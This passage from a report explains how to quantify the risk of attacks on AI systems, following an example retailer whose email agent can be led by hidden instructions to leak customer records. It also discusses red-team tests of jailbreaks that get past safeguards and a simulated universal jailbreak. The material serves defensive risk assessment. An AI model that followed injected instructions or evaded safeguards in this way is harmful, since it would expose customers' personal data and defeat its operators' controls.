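Shapira and colleagues applied FRAME to six real systems from different organisations. Two are used in telecommunications, one to steer traffic in a mobile network and the other to direct satellite beams. The others score customer reviews, detect malware in email, rank images by quality, and judge how relevant products are. None is an agent that reads messages and acts on them.

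People who worked on each system filled in the questionnaire, then said whether they agreed that FRAME's top five attacks were the most serious. Three experts in attacks on machine learning also read the system descriptions and FRAME's results, and assessed the results together. They gave FRAME an average of 9 out of 10 for overall accuracy. For individual attacks in the top five, they gave 9.2 for the accuracy of the scores and 8.9 for relevance.

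These ratings show that experts find the rankings plausible. They are weaker evidence that the rankings are correct, because the experts saw FRAME's answer before giving their own, and people who start from a reasonable list tend to adjust it only slightly. The three experts also reached their ratings together, so there is only one opinion per system. The owners' agreement is partly circular, since they supplied the damage ratings used in the scores. If an owner says that false outputs would be disastrous, FRAME will rank attacks that cause false outputs highly, and the owner will probably agree.

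A stronger test would have experts rank the attacks before seeing FRAME's results, then compare the two rankings. An even stronger one would give different red teams the same budget for each attack and check whether the attacks with the highest likelihood scores succeed most often. The experts did point out that FRAME's questionnaire has no question about how many queries an attack needs. This matters for adaptive attackers because an attack that needs thousands of queries is easier for the defender to notice.

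Shapira and colleagues also show how to update a score after adding a defence, in this case retraining a model on examples of attacks. They multiply the old score by the attack success rate that researchers have reported against retrained models. For the system that scores customer reviews, the top attack has a 30% success rate after retraining, so its score falls from 5.98 to 1.80.

The old score already includes a success rate, so this calculation counts success twice. If the original rate was 80%, the new score should be 5.98 × 0.3 ÷ 0.8 = 2.24, not 1.80. Even if retraining left the rate at 80%, this method would lower the score by a fifth. The 30% may also be too low for an attacker who adapts to the retrained model. To fix both problems, the retailer could replace the old success rate with the new one and measure the new rate with an adaptive red team.

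### Scores from a developer and a vendor

Companies that build or protect AI systems have their own formulas. NVIDIA, the chip maker, scores each hazard in an AI product from 1 to 64. Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, describe the formula:

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency runs from 1 to 4, and each of the other four inputs is 0.5, 1 or 2. A rare, brief, gradual hazard that is local and easy to detect scores 1, and the worst combination scores 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. Including detectability makes sense for data theft, because an unnoticed leak can continue for months.

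But the formula has no input for the size of the harm. Its "severity" consists of how long the harm lasts and how quickly it begins. If the retailer considers a leak moderately likely (3), permanent and instantaneous (2 + 2), and hard to detect and random (1 + 2), the score is 36, whether the leak exposes one address or a million. The document's sample form also shows a disinformation risk scored at 49, which the published values can't produce because the possible scores jump from 48 to 64.

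Simkin and colleagues regard the relative level of risk as more informative than the exact number, but a company still has to decide which level is too high. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the published safety frameworks of twelve AI developers and gave each less than 25% for defining how much risk the developer will tolerate. Without such a limit, the retailer can't use a score of 36 to decide whether to release its agent.

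Snyk, a security software company, uses the ASR as the likelihood in its own method. One advantage over AIVSS is that a measured rate shows whether a defence has cut successful attacks by half or by 99%. But the ASR is only V, so a score based on it alone would be the same for an agent that faces two campaigns a year and one that faces 200.

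## Estimating losses as ranges instead of scores

An estimate of yearly losses rises with the number of campaigns, unlike a severity score. It is also in euros, so the retailer can compare it directly with the price of a control. To make the estimate, the retailer replaces each level with a number or, if it is unsure, with a distribution, which is a range of values and the chance of each.

### Simulating a year of losses

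Suppose the retailer expects 50 campaigns a year to steal customer records, each campaign has a 2% chance of success, and each theft costs €40,000 (all invented figures). It can then expect one theft and a loss of €40,000 a year. If the number of campaigns varies randomly around an average of 50, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − e⁻¹, or 63%.

The expected loss is an average over many possible years. On these figures, there is a 37% chance of no theft, a 37% chance of one, an 18% chance of two, and an 8% chance of three or more. Three or more thefts would cost at least €120,000.

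When the inputs are themselves uncertain, analysts usually run a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer plays out the coming year thousands of times:

1. Draw a yearly rate of campaigns and a chance of success from their distributions.
2. Use them to draw the number of thefts in that year.
3. Draw a loss for each theft and add up the losses.
4. Repeat, for example 10,000 times, then sort the yearly totals. The share of totals above €200,000 is the estimated chance of losing more than €200,000.

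The third step matters because thefts differ greatly in size. Suppose 99 thefts in 100 expose a few records and cost €10,000, and one in 100 exposes the whole database and costs €3 million. The average is still about €40,000, but the retailer now has a 1% chance each year of a loss that could bankrupt it. A simulation of 100 years would have a 37% chance of including no such loss, so estimating the risk of such rare losses requires simulating many more years.

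### When the attack rate is unknown

The retailer can use a red team to measure a campaign's chance of success, and it can estimate the cost of a theft from legal fees and staff time. It knows far less about how many campaigns to expect. If it can only narrow the number to between 5 and 500 a year, the chance of at least one theft ranges from about 10% to nearly 100%.

The rate affects the expected loss much more than the other inputs do. In this table, one input varies while the other two keep their original values.

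| Input | Range | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigns per year | 5 to 500 | €4,000 to €400,000 |
| Success per campaign | 1 to 4% | €20,000 to €80,000 |
| Loss per theft | €20,000 to €80,000 | €20,000 to €80,000 |

More red-teaming would narrow the second range but would barely narrow the estimate as a whole. Counting attacks would help more.

To run the simulation, the retailer must also decide how likely each rate in the range is. One option is to treat every doubling as equally likely, so that 5 to 10 campaigns is as likely as 250 to 500. The rate is then equally likely to be below or above 50 campaigns. This case is simple enough to calculate exactly.

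| Thefts in the year | Loss | Rate known to be 50 | Rate between 5 and 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €0 | 37% | 40% |
| 1 | €40,000 | 37% | 20% |
| 2 | €80,000 | 18% | 11% |
| 3 to 6 | €120,000 to €240,000 | 8% | 20% |
| 7 or more | €280,000 or more | less than 0.01% | 10% |

The chance of at least one theft hardly changes, but the chance of seven or more rises from almost zero to 10%. The expected loss more than doubles, to €86,000, because the high rates raise the average more than the low rates lower it.

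If the true rate is 500, about 87% of years will bring seven or more thefts, and if it is 5, practically none will, so the 10% doesn't mean that the retailer will have such a year once a decade. The spread in the last column comes partly from luck but mostly from the retailer's uncertainty about the rate, which better records could reduce. The retailer should therefore also report separate results for a low, a middle and a high rate.

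The expected loss also depends on the choice of distribution. With a minimum of 5, a most likely value of 50 and a maximum of 500, a triangular distribution has an average of 185 campaigns, which gives an expected loss of €148,000. A PERT distribution, a smoother shape that gives more weight to the most likely value, has an average of 117.5 and gives €94,000. Nothing in the retailer's evidence favours one shape over another. If the retailer can't justify any distribution, it can compare its options across the whole uncertainty set.

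### The break-even attack rate

The retailer may not need to name a rate at all. Suppose a control costs €10,000 a year and prevents 80% of successful thefts. Without it, each campaign costs the retailer 2% × €40,000 = €800 on average, so the control saves €640 per campaign. It pays for itself above 10,000 ÷ 640, or about 16 campaigns a year. In general:

break-even rate = yearly cost of the control ÷ (share of successes removed × chance of success × loss per success)

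The retailer now only has to judge whether it faces more than 16 campaigns a year, or roughly one every three weeks. People who couldn't choose a number between 5 and 500 may well agree on that. The retailer may also be able to answer the question from its logs. If the filter catches every campaign, six months without a recorded one would mean the rate is probably below six a year, which would rule the control out. The same six months wouldn't rule it out if the filter catches only a fifth of campaigns.

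The 80% figure must still hold after attackers adapt to the control. If it comes from a static test, the real figure could be much lower, which would raise the break-even rate.

| Successes removed after attackers adapt | Break-even rate |
|---|---|
| 80% | 16 campaigns a year |
| 40% | 31 |
| 20% | 63 |
| 10% | 125 |

Thefts that move to another route also reduce the control's benefit. If a quarter of the thefts it blocks happen by telephone instead, the net reduction is 60% and the break-even rate is 21.

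The retailer still has to estimate the chance of success and the loss per theft. If either is half as large as estimated, the break-even rate doubles. The calculation also treats a small chance of a €3 million loss the same as frequent small losses with the same average. A retailer that couldn't survive the large loss could reasonably buy the control even if the rate is below break-even.

### From red-team effort to yearly risk

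A good defence can also make attackers give up. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) models this effect for a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant could help novices cause large-scale harm. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Here, the developer argues that the expected harm from misuse stays below a fixed threshold.

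The red team tries to get useful answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long each tester takes. Banning the testers' accounts would slow the test, so the developer instead adds to a tester's recorded time whenever a ban would have occurred. A separate test measures how long it takes to get a new account.

The red team supplies only one of the inputs to the risk model.

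| Input | Source |
|---|---|
| Number of attempts | expert judgement |
| Damage per successful attempt | expert judgement |
| How long attackers are willing to work | expert judgement |
| Chance of success after a given time without the assistant | expert judgement |
| The same chance with an assistant that has no safeguards | experts, using tests of the model's capabilities |
| Number of requests an attacker makes per day | experts, using the same tests |
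| Extra time needed to get past the safeguards | red team |

The yearly risk is the number of attempts multiplied by the average chance of success and the damage per success. The model assumes that attackers who get past the safeguards make the same requests as they would without safeguards, but take longer.

Suppose there are ten attempts a year. An attacker who gets 100 answers has a 10% chance of success, and one who gets fewer has none. Getting 100 answers takes 20 days without safeguards, at five answers a day, and 70 days if evading the safeguards adds half a day per answer. If 40% of attackers would work for 20 days but only 5% would work for 70, the safeguards reduce the expected number of successes from 0.4 to 0.05 a year.

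The developer then subtracts the risk that would exist without the assistant. If novices would achieve 0.02 successes a year on their own, the assistant adds 0.03. (The printed formula for the risk without the assistant uses the success rate with an unsafeguarded one. This is almost certainly a slip, since it would make the added risk negative whenever safeguards slow attackers down.)

Most of this reduction depends on attackers' patience, which the red team can't measure. If 20% of attackers would work for 70 days, the expected number of successes would be four times as high, at 0.2, with the same red-team results.

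Clymer and colleagues also simulate the release of a universal jailbreak, a method that makes the assistant answer any request as if it had no safeguards. Simulated attackers start at random times. When the jailbreak appears, attackers already at work keep their progress and work faster from then on. In the example, the risk passes the threshold three months after the release, so a developer that can repair the safeguards or restrict access within one month has enough time.

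The three-month margin comes from example inputs, and the simulation assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change the number or timing of attempts. That assumption is doubtful because news of a working jailbreak could attract many more people. The margin would also disappear for harms that an attacker can cause within days, as Clymer and colleagues acknowledge.

They describe the work as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. Some of its inputs are distributions, but its main output is a single figure for expected harm. They concede that some of the assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can make all of them conservative. The developer is hypothetical, so there are no real outcomes to compare with the estimate. The retailer could still borrow the central idea by having its red team record the hours spent on each theft as well as the success rate, since an attack that takes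 40 hours will deter most people who hope to sell one customer's address.

### Dependence between steps

Many attacks take several steps, and multiplying the average chances of success at each step can badly underestimate the chance that the whole attack succeeds. Suppose an email has to pass the retailer's filter, make the agent follow its instructions, and get the stolen data past a check on outgoing replies. One attacker in five is skilled and has an 80% chance at each step, while the others have a 10% chance, regardless of what happened at earlier steps. The average chance at each step is 24%, which multiplies to about 1.4% for all three. The actual chance is about 10%, because the attackers who pass the first step are mostly skilled and so are likely to pass the others.

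The average chance of success at each step is 24%, and multiplying the three averages gives a 1.4% chance of completing all three. But skilled attackers complete all three steps 51% of the time and the others 0.1% of the time, so the true average is 10.3%, more than seven times as high. Multiplying the averages gives too low a figure because the emails that pass the filter come mostly from skilled attackers, who are also good at the remaining steps.

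The retailer can avoid this error by measuring each step only among the attacks that completed every earlier step. In the example, 24% of attacks pass the filter, 57% of those make the agent obey, and 76% of those get the data out. Multiplying these rates gives the correct overall success rate of 10.3%.

Dependence between the steps of an attack can also reduce its chance of success. To pass the filter, an attacker might have to word an instruction so cautiously that the agent ignores it. Multiplying the separate chances of passing the filter and of the agent following the instruction would then overestimate the risk.

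Cox's objection to the three-factor formula also applies to simulations that draw each input independently. If campaigns are most frequent when they are most likely to succeed, drawing their number and their chance of success independently underestimates the number of thefts.

### SaferAI's nine cyber models

SaferAI, the non-profit that tried structured expert elicitation on AI-assisted cyberattacks, built the most detailed of these models. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) describe nine scenarios, from amateurs who redirect invoice payments to a state that steals weapons designs, and estimate how much AI increases the yearly economic damage in each.

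Each model multiplies four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success. To estimate the chance of success, the model divides an attack into steps using ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of conventional hacking methods, which lists 14 types of step, such as gaining initial access and moving through the network. An attempt succeeds only if the attacker completes every step included in the model.

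Experts estimate the chance that each step succeeds, assuming the previous one did. Multiplying these estimates gives the right overall probability if nobody can reach a step without completing all the earlier ones. But if experts think only about the step immediately before, they can miss part of the dependence between steps. In the three-step example above, that would give 7.7% instead of 10.3%.

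The models start from a baseline without useful AI, drawn from police and government reports, security companies' statistics and case studies. Estimating a single input, such as the number of groups that attack smaller businesses with ransomware (software that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to unlock them), can take a lot of judgement.

| Step in the estimate | Source | Groups left |
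|---|---|---|
| Groups that rent ransomware from eight large suppliers | assumption, based partly on one supplier's known size | 700 |
| About a third are teams of around ten people | assumption | 200 |
| 40% attack businesses of this size | assumption, informed by industry reports | 80 |
| 40% both encrypt and steal data | a security website's statistics | 32 |
| 29% break in through a software flaw | a security company's survey | about 10 |

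Murray and colleagues give a range of 1 to 40 around this estimate by setting the shares at several steps all low or all high. But they keep the initial 700 fixed even though it is also an assumption, so the true uncertainty could be wider.

To estimate the effect of AI, the researchers link each quantity to scores on Cybench, a set of hacking-competition tasks, or BountyBench, which uses real software flaws. An expert estimates, for example, how many more groups would attack if AI could solve a particular task. For the small-business ransomware model, nine human experts each made 50 estimates. For the other eight models, the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five different security experts.

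The simulation turns each expert's low, best and high values into distributions, picks one expert at a time and draws all the inputs from that expert's answers. This preserves dependence between the answers. If one expert expects 10 campaigns with a 1% chance of success each and another expects 500 with a 4% chance, they expect an average of about 10 successes. Mixing their answers at random would lower that average to 6.4.

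The best AI systems of late 2025 increased the estimated damage in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase in the amateur invoice fraud scenario. An AI that could solve all the benchmark tasks would increase it further. None of the four quantities was the main cause across all the scenarios. The results assume that attackers have full access to the AI's capabilities and that defenders don't improve.

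The estimated damage fell in two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts' belief that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. But the language model often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which removed some of the very high values and lowered the average. At least part of the apparent reduction is therefore a side effect of the method.

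In the ransomware model, the probability estimates of human experts and experts simulated by a language model differed by 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The ransomware model multiplies these quantities, so if all three were 70% lower, the total would be 97% lower. The two groups' estimates of the increase in total damage could therefore differ by more than a factor of ten.

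The reported uncertainty grows as the AI becomes more capable. The human estimates have such a long upper tail that their average lies above the 75th percentile. These ranges describe uncertainty about the average yearly damage, but not how much damage would vary from year to year, so they don't give the chance of an exceptionally bad year. Murray and colleagues suggest modelling extreme losses separately.

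Specialists reviewed the baselines, and one checked the language model's estimates for implausible values. Such reviews can catch obvious errors but don't test the predictions against actual losses. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions but think the models can help set priorities. Even that requires caution, because the two scenarios with falling damage show that the method can affect the direction of a result as well as its size.

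### Probabilistic risk assessment with bands

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) keeps the event trees of probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) but replaces exact probabilities with broad bands. The assessor samples many different ways an AI system could harm society and examines each in less detail.

The assessor works through a list of the system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, its access to the outside world and the areas of life it could affect. For each item, the assessor describes step by step how harm could follow. One of their examples resembles the retailer's problem. An attacker plants a document in the collection an AI agent searches, and the agent later retrieves it and forwards sensitive data to an outsider.

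The assessor then assigns a severity level and a likelihood level. The six severity levels are defined by deaths, economic damage and other harms, and each likelihood level is defined by a range of odds over the assessment period. The assessor makes these estimates by judgement, supported by whatever tests, incident data and models are available. A spreadsheet combines the estimates into a report card.

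The main weakness of words such as "unlikely" is that assessors can mean different odds by them. Defining each band as a range of odds avoids this. But the uncertainty grows quickly when the chances of several steps are multiplied. If each of three steps has a chance between 1% and 10%, the chance of the whole sequence is between one in a million and one in a thousand.

When assessors disagree, they compare their reasoning and select the highest reasonable estimates to avoid underestimating the risk. This is prudent for a single estimate, but overestimates can compound when several estimates are multiplied together. If the team overestimates each of four steps by a factor of two, the result is 16 times too high. The retailer couldn't fairly compare that result with an ordinary expected loss for another system.

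Wisakanto and colleagues record uncertainty in the width of the bands and in a log of assumptions, evidence and the effect of changing critical assumptions. Validation was at an early stage, and users were starting to test an alpha version of the spreadsheet.

### Do the numbers claim too much?

Wisakanto and colleagues argue that exact probabilities for unprecedented events give false precision, and that coarse bands reduce this problem. Simulation can make the false precision worse. With 10,000 runs, the retailer could calculate its 60% chance of a theft to within about one percentage point, although the true chance could be anything from 10% to nearly 100%. More runs reduce the simulation's random error but add no knowledge about attackers.

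Krisper and Wall, the critics of risk matrices, would reply that choosing a level requires the same guesses. Suppose the retailer calls a yearly chance of theft between one third and two thirds "Moderate". If each campaign has a 2% chance of success, an assessor who chooses that level has implicitly estimated between 20 and 55 campaigns a year. Because the estimate is not stated, a colleague who expects 200 campaigns has nothing specific to dispute. Murray and colleagues similarly argue that publishing their numbers lets experts see exactly where they disagree.

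This reply is a convincing argument for writing down the inputs, but not for trusting the output. A range can also overstate certainty if the experts made it too narrow, and readers often remember the central figure and forget the rest. The retailer should round its €86,000 figure heavily and always quote it with the assumed range of 5 to 500 campaigns.

Clymer and colleagues believe that an uncertain model is generally better than none, but urge caution when the conclusion is sensitive to the model's details. The retailer can use the break-even rate to check for this sensitivity. The control pays for itself above 16 campaigns, so if the retailer's experts disagree about whether to expect 100 or 500, it is worth buying either way, provided it still works once attackers adapt. If they disagree about whether to expect 5 or 50, the decision depends on the actual rate, which nobody knows, and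 the retailer would do better to spend a few months counting attacks than to refine the simulation.

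## Reporting a rating, acting on it and revising it

If an assessor reports only that the email agent's risk is "High", a manager can't tell what would lower the risk or whether the rating still applies after a model update. The assessor should record everything the rating depends on, with the evidence for each part. The record should include assumptions because an entire assessment may become invalid when an assumption about the system or its mitigations fails, as Wisakanto and colleagues point out.

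### One completed record

The retailer might record the theft of customer data as follows (the figures are invented). The agent has run as a pilot for two months and can read every customer record.

| Part | Entry | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Hidden instructions in an email make the agent reply with another customer's record | Attack tree; emails that worked in the red-team test |
| Threat source | Outsider with moderate skill who sells personal data | Fraud attempts in the existing inbox |
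| Access | Can email the agent, read its replies and practise on a copy of the model | Data flow diagram |
| Budget | 200 emails per campaign, rewritten after each reply | Cost of sending; expert estimates |
| Period | 12 months from release | Date of the next scheduled review |
| Attempts | 5 to 50 campaigns, best estimate 20 | Pilot logs, corrected for attacks the filter missed; expert estimates |
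| Success per campaign | 3 to 24%, best estimate 10% | Adaptive test in which 3 of 30 campaigns succeeded |
| Likelihood | 14% to nearly 100%, best estimate 88% | Calculated from attempts and success, assuming independent campaigns |
| Impact | €40,000 per theft; possible physical danger to a customer in hiding | Legal fees and staff time; judgement |
| Controls assumed | Current email filter and current model version | Both were running during the test |
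| Rating | High | Likelihood and impact levels fixed before the test |
| What would change it | Limiting the agent to the verified customer's own records; a new model; a published attack | Attack tree; list of triggers |

OWASP's report format for AIVSS requires the system's name, the date, the assessor, the CVSS answers, the ten capability factors and the resulting scores. It has no field for the period covered, the expected number of attempts, the attacker's budget or the test that justifies a mitigation factor. A retailer that uses the format should add these, because without them a reader can't tell how much of a score depends on an untested filter.

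### Acceptance thresholds and release gates

According to Kressel and colleagues, an organisation can accept, transfer or ignore the risk that remains after its controls, or manage it by other means such as insurance or contingency planning. An acceptance threshold is the most risk the organisation will accept. The retailer should set it before the test, when nobody yet knows which figure would allow the release.

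Suppose the retailer will accept at most a 5% chance a year that the agent leaks another customer's record. It should compare this threshold with the whole range in the record:

- If the whole range is below the threshold, the retailer can release the agent.
- If the whole range is above it, the retailer should refuse, however uncertain the exact figure is.
- If the threshold lies inside the range, the retailer needs better evidence, another control, or a named manager who accepts the risk in writing.

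The range in the record starts at 14%, well above the 5% yearly limit, so the retailer should refuse, even though its estimates of the number of campaigns differ by a factor of ten. More testing is unlikely to help. With 50 campaigns a year, the limit allows each campaign only a 0.1% chance of success, and the red team would have to run about 2,900 campaigns without a success to show this. Restricting the agent's database account to the verified customer's own records is cheaper, and the retailer can check the restriction directly.

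OWASP divides the decision between two groups. A governance board, with members from security, legal, privacy and the business, decides which kinds of agent the company allows, where they may run and which controls each risk class needs. A classification committee then places each agent in a High, Moderate or Low class before deployment and after major changes. The class determines how much review and red-teaming the agent needs, whether a person must approve its actions, and whether the board or a smaller release committee must approve its release.

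OWASP doesn't specify what AIVSS score puts an agent in the High class, and the committee also uses its own judgement, so two companies could make different decisions about agents with the same score. A fixed cut-off would send almost every agent to the board, because AIVSS rates most flaws in a capable agent High or Critical. The retailer could instead base its gate on the threshold and the record, with signatures from one person in security and one in privacy.

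### Decision trees that lead to an action

In Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), an assessor answers a few questions about a flaw and follows a decision tree to an action, without computing a score. Spring, Hatleback and colleagues (2019) proposed it in *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response* as an alternative to CVSS, arguing that decisions are not numbers. They note that CVSS scores are meant to be accurate only to within half a point. Under their assumption about the error, a score of 8.9, which is officially High, has a 40% chance of really being Critical.

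The US cybersecurity agency CISA (2022) publishes a version with four possible actions. "Track" means fixing the flaw within the normal update schedule, and "Track\*" adds closer monitoring. "Attend" means involving supervisors and fixing the flaw sooner than normal. "Act" means involving leadership and fixing it as soon as possible.

CISA wrote its tree for published software flaws that affect government and critical infrastructure, so the retailer has to adapt some of the questions. For prompt injection against its agent, the answers could be:

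1. **Exploitation: public proof of concept.** A well-known method is enough for this answer, even if nobody has published an exploit for this particular agent.
2. **Automatable: yes.** A program can find the address, write the emails, send them and read the replies.
3. **Technical impact: total.** The agent can disclose every customer record.
4. **Mission and well-being: medium.** The agent supports the business without being essential to it, and a leaked address could lead to injury.

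These answers lead to Track\*. The table shows how the action changes if the retailer limits the agent's access or if a credible source reports that attackers are using the method.

| Records the agent can read | Known method, no reported attacks | Reported attacks |
|---|---|---|
| All customers' | Track\* | Act |
| Only the verified customer's | Track | Attend |

SSVC suits systems with unknown attack rates because assessors can answer its exploitation question from what has already happened, without predicting how often attacks will occur. But the answer can be hard to choose for an AI agent because public databases already contain dozens of prompt injection incidents. An assessor who counts any of them would answer "active" and reach Act, while one who counts only attacks on this agent would stay at Track\*.

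CISA offers no "unknown" answer. It picks the most reasonable value based on earlier events, and acknowledges that this requires reliable historical evidence. If the retailer lacks that evidence, it can follow both branches and, if they lead to different actions, take the more urgent one.

Organisations can also change the actions at the ends of the branches. CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates responses to software flaws, explains that these actions reflect how much risk a team is willing to accept. Two teams may choose different actions for the same answers, provided each documents its choice and applies it consistently.

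### When impact should decide alone

When the retailer can't put a useful upper limit on the likelihood, it should base its decision on impact alone if a single occurrence would be both intolerable and irreversible. One example is giving a violent man the address of a former partner who is hiding from him. Microsoft advises teams to define actions that a system should never take. It also advises them to rethink a feature they can't defend without unacceptable harm, instead of accepting the risk by default.

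This rule can still allow useful systems because it requires only a credible limit, below the threshold, on the chance of severe harm. Any agent that reads messages and looks things up has some conceivable route to such harm, and no test can show that the chance is zero, but a control can provide the required limit where a test can't. The rule also applies to a capability rather than the whole agent, so the retailer can release an agent that answers questions about deliveries and still refuse to let it read addresses.

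The objection has more force when the dangerous capability is the purpose of the product, as with an agent that helps a women's refuge find its clients' records. Blocking an agent also has drawbacks, and the existing process may be no safer. If the retailer's telephone staff already give addresses to convincing callers, blocking the agent does not remove that danger. The retailer should therefore keep its list of such harms short, require a description of how each one could happen, and compare the agent with the process it would replace.

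### When to rate again

A rating applies to a particular system facing particular attackers, so a change in either can make it wrong.

| Trigger | Why the old rating may be wrong | What to redo |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The new model may resist the old attacks and fail against others | The adaptive test |
| New tool or permission | A manipulated agent can do more damage or send data out by a new route | Attack tree, impact and test |
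| Published attack | People with less skill can copy it, so attempts and successes may both rise | Try variations of the attack; revise the number of campaigns |
| Saturated test | When almost every attack fails, the test no longer shows what a stronger attacker could do | Commission a stronger test |
| Incident at a similar operator | Attackers have a motive and a working method, and may try the retailer next | Search the logs; check for the same route |
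| Change in who can reach the system | A public chat window, for example, brings new attackers and makes each attempt cheaper | Threat sources, attempts and budget |

A retailer that rents its model should ask the supplier to announce updates or let it stay on a fixed version. Otherwise, the first trigger could occur unnoticed.

OWASP also recommends scheduled reviews, such as quarterly or annual ones. These can catch gradual changes, like a slow rise in attack emails, that never set off a trigger. OWASP warns that combinations of agents, tools and workflows can create risks that reviewing each part separately would miss. For example, permission to read records and permission to send email may each look harmless, but together they are enough to steal the records.

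### Checking the raters

The simplest check is to have two teams rate the same system without consulting each other. If both receive the same documents and test results, any disagreement comes from their judgement. If each team collects its own evidence, the comparison also tests how they search for it. The teams should compare every part of the record, since two errors can cancel out in the final rating. When they discuss their differences, they should keep their original answers alongside any revisions.

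The share of identical ratings can be misleading because some agreement happens by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two teams each rate 90% of risks High and the rest Moderate, they would agree 82% of the time even if they assigned those ratings at random. If they actually agree 85% of the time, kappa is only 0.17, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

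For ordered levels, a weighted kappa counts a disagreement between High and Moderate as less serious than one between High and Low. *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025) recommends weighted kappa for checking AI systems that score risks, with a stricter standard for high-risk cases. It also recommends reporting the plain percentage of agreement alongside kappa, because kappa is hard to interpret when nearly all the ratings are at one level.

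People who use CVSS often rate the same flaw differently. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 196 users of version 3.1, who rated common types of flaws. They disagreed about where the attacker has to be, whether another person has to act, and whether the damage spreads to other components. Nine months later, 59 of them rated the same flaws again, and 68% of this group gave different severity ratings than they had the first time.

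Each participant rated about four flaws, so if the 68% includes everyone who changed at least one rating, about a quarter of the individual ratings may have changed. The inconsistency was related more to the CVSS questions than to the raters' experience. Wunder and colleagues describe an earlier study in which 38% of ratings differed in severity from those in the US government's vulnerability database. In their own survey, 85% of users considered CVSS inconsistent, but 80% still found it useful.

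SSVC doesn't remove the problem. In a pilot by Spring and colleagues, six analysts, including the people who designed the method, rated nine flaws from identical information sheets. Their agreement, measured by a version of kappa for several raters, was 0.81 for the state of exploitation and 0.68 for technical impact, which they could look up. It was only 0.15 for the effect on the organisation's mission and 0.12 for safety, where they had to judge how much harm would follow.

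Kappa was 0.30 for the complete path that an organisation applying a fix would follow through the tree. This measure counts two analysts as disagreeing if they take different paths to the same action. Spring and colleagues revised the questions afterwards but didn't repeat the test before publishing.

There is less evidence for methods designed for AI, and most of it covers only part of a rating. The most direct test comes from *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026), which used AIVSS to score 48 threats to a Google protocol that lets AI agents make payments. Eight raters then scored threats to test whether independent experts would agree on severity levels. Such raters can often agree by chance, because AIVSS has only four levels and 40 of the 48 threats never reached High.

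Two assessors can differ on how strong a defence is. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors scored 30 controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same score for 60% of the controls and were within one level for 96.7%. Weighted kappa was 0.58 or 0.73, depending on the weight given to small disagreements. Most disagreements arose when documents described a control but nothing showed that the system enforced it. The retailer can avoid many of these disagreements by accepting only settings, logs or test results as evidence.

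*The Same Zero* (2026) reports kappas of 0.77 to 0.88 for classifying defences, but the raters in those comparisons were copies of language models from the same family. The paper acknowledges that these kappas measure whether the procedure is reproducible, not whether the answers are right.

The 2026 OWASP list of risks for language-model applications has a related weakness. According to *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026), a single reviewer made the final decision on all 1,200 incidents used to calibrate its classifier, and overruled the models' consensus on 553 of them. With only one reviewer, there is no way to measure agreement between reviewers. The practitioners' vote and the incident data may also agree no more than they would by chance, since the kappa between them was 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57.

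None of these studies had separate teams estimate both the likelihood and the impact of attacks on the same deployed agent. A retailer that wants to know how well its assessors agree has to run that comparison itself.

Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that the teams are right, because they may all be making the same mistake. The retailer can test accuracy by having assessors forecast events that it can check later, such as "the red team will steal a record from the next model version within 200 emails". It can score these forecasts with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A 20% forecast scores 0.04 if the event doesn't happen and 0.64 if it does. Thefts are too rare to score many forecasts about them, so most questions should be about test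 results and attack counts.

### Matching the method to the decision

| Decision | Method | Least evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Which controls to add to one agent | Attack tree and risk matrix | Data flow diagram; a check of which routes each control closes |
| Which flaws in the surrounding software to patch first | SSVC, with EPSS where a flaw has a CVE number | Dated evidence of exploitation; the effect on the business |
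| Which flaws within one agent to fix first | CVSS or AIVSS levels, ignoring decimals | Answers from two assessors; an adaptive test, or proof of enforcement, for each mitigation |
| Whether to buy a control | Break-even attack rate | Price; successes prevented after attackers adapt; loss per success |
| How to divide a budget among different risks | Loss ranges | Ranges for attempts, success and loss for every risk |
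| Where to defend when attackers can switch routes | Re-rating every route, or the lowest worst-case loss | A list of routes, including those without AI; at least two assumptions about where attackers go |
| Whether to release an agent | Acceptance threshold compared with the whole range | Adaptive test of the exact configuration, or a control that works whatever the attacker writes; a range for campaigns |
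| Whether to allow a capability that could cause irreversible harm | Impact alone, if nobody can limit the likelihood | A described route to the harm; a comparison with the existing process |
| Whether an old rating still applies | Triggers and scheduled reviews | The original record; current versions, permissions and logs |
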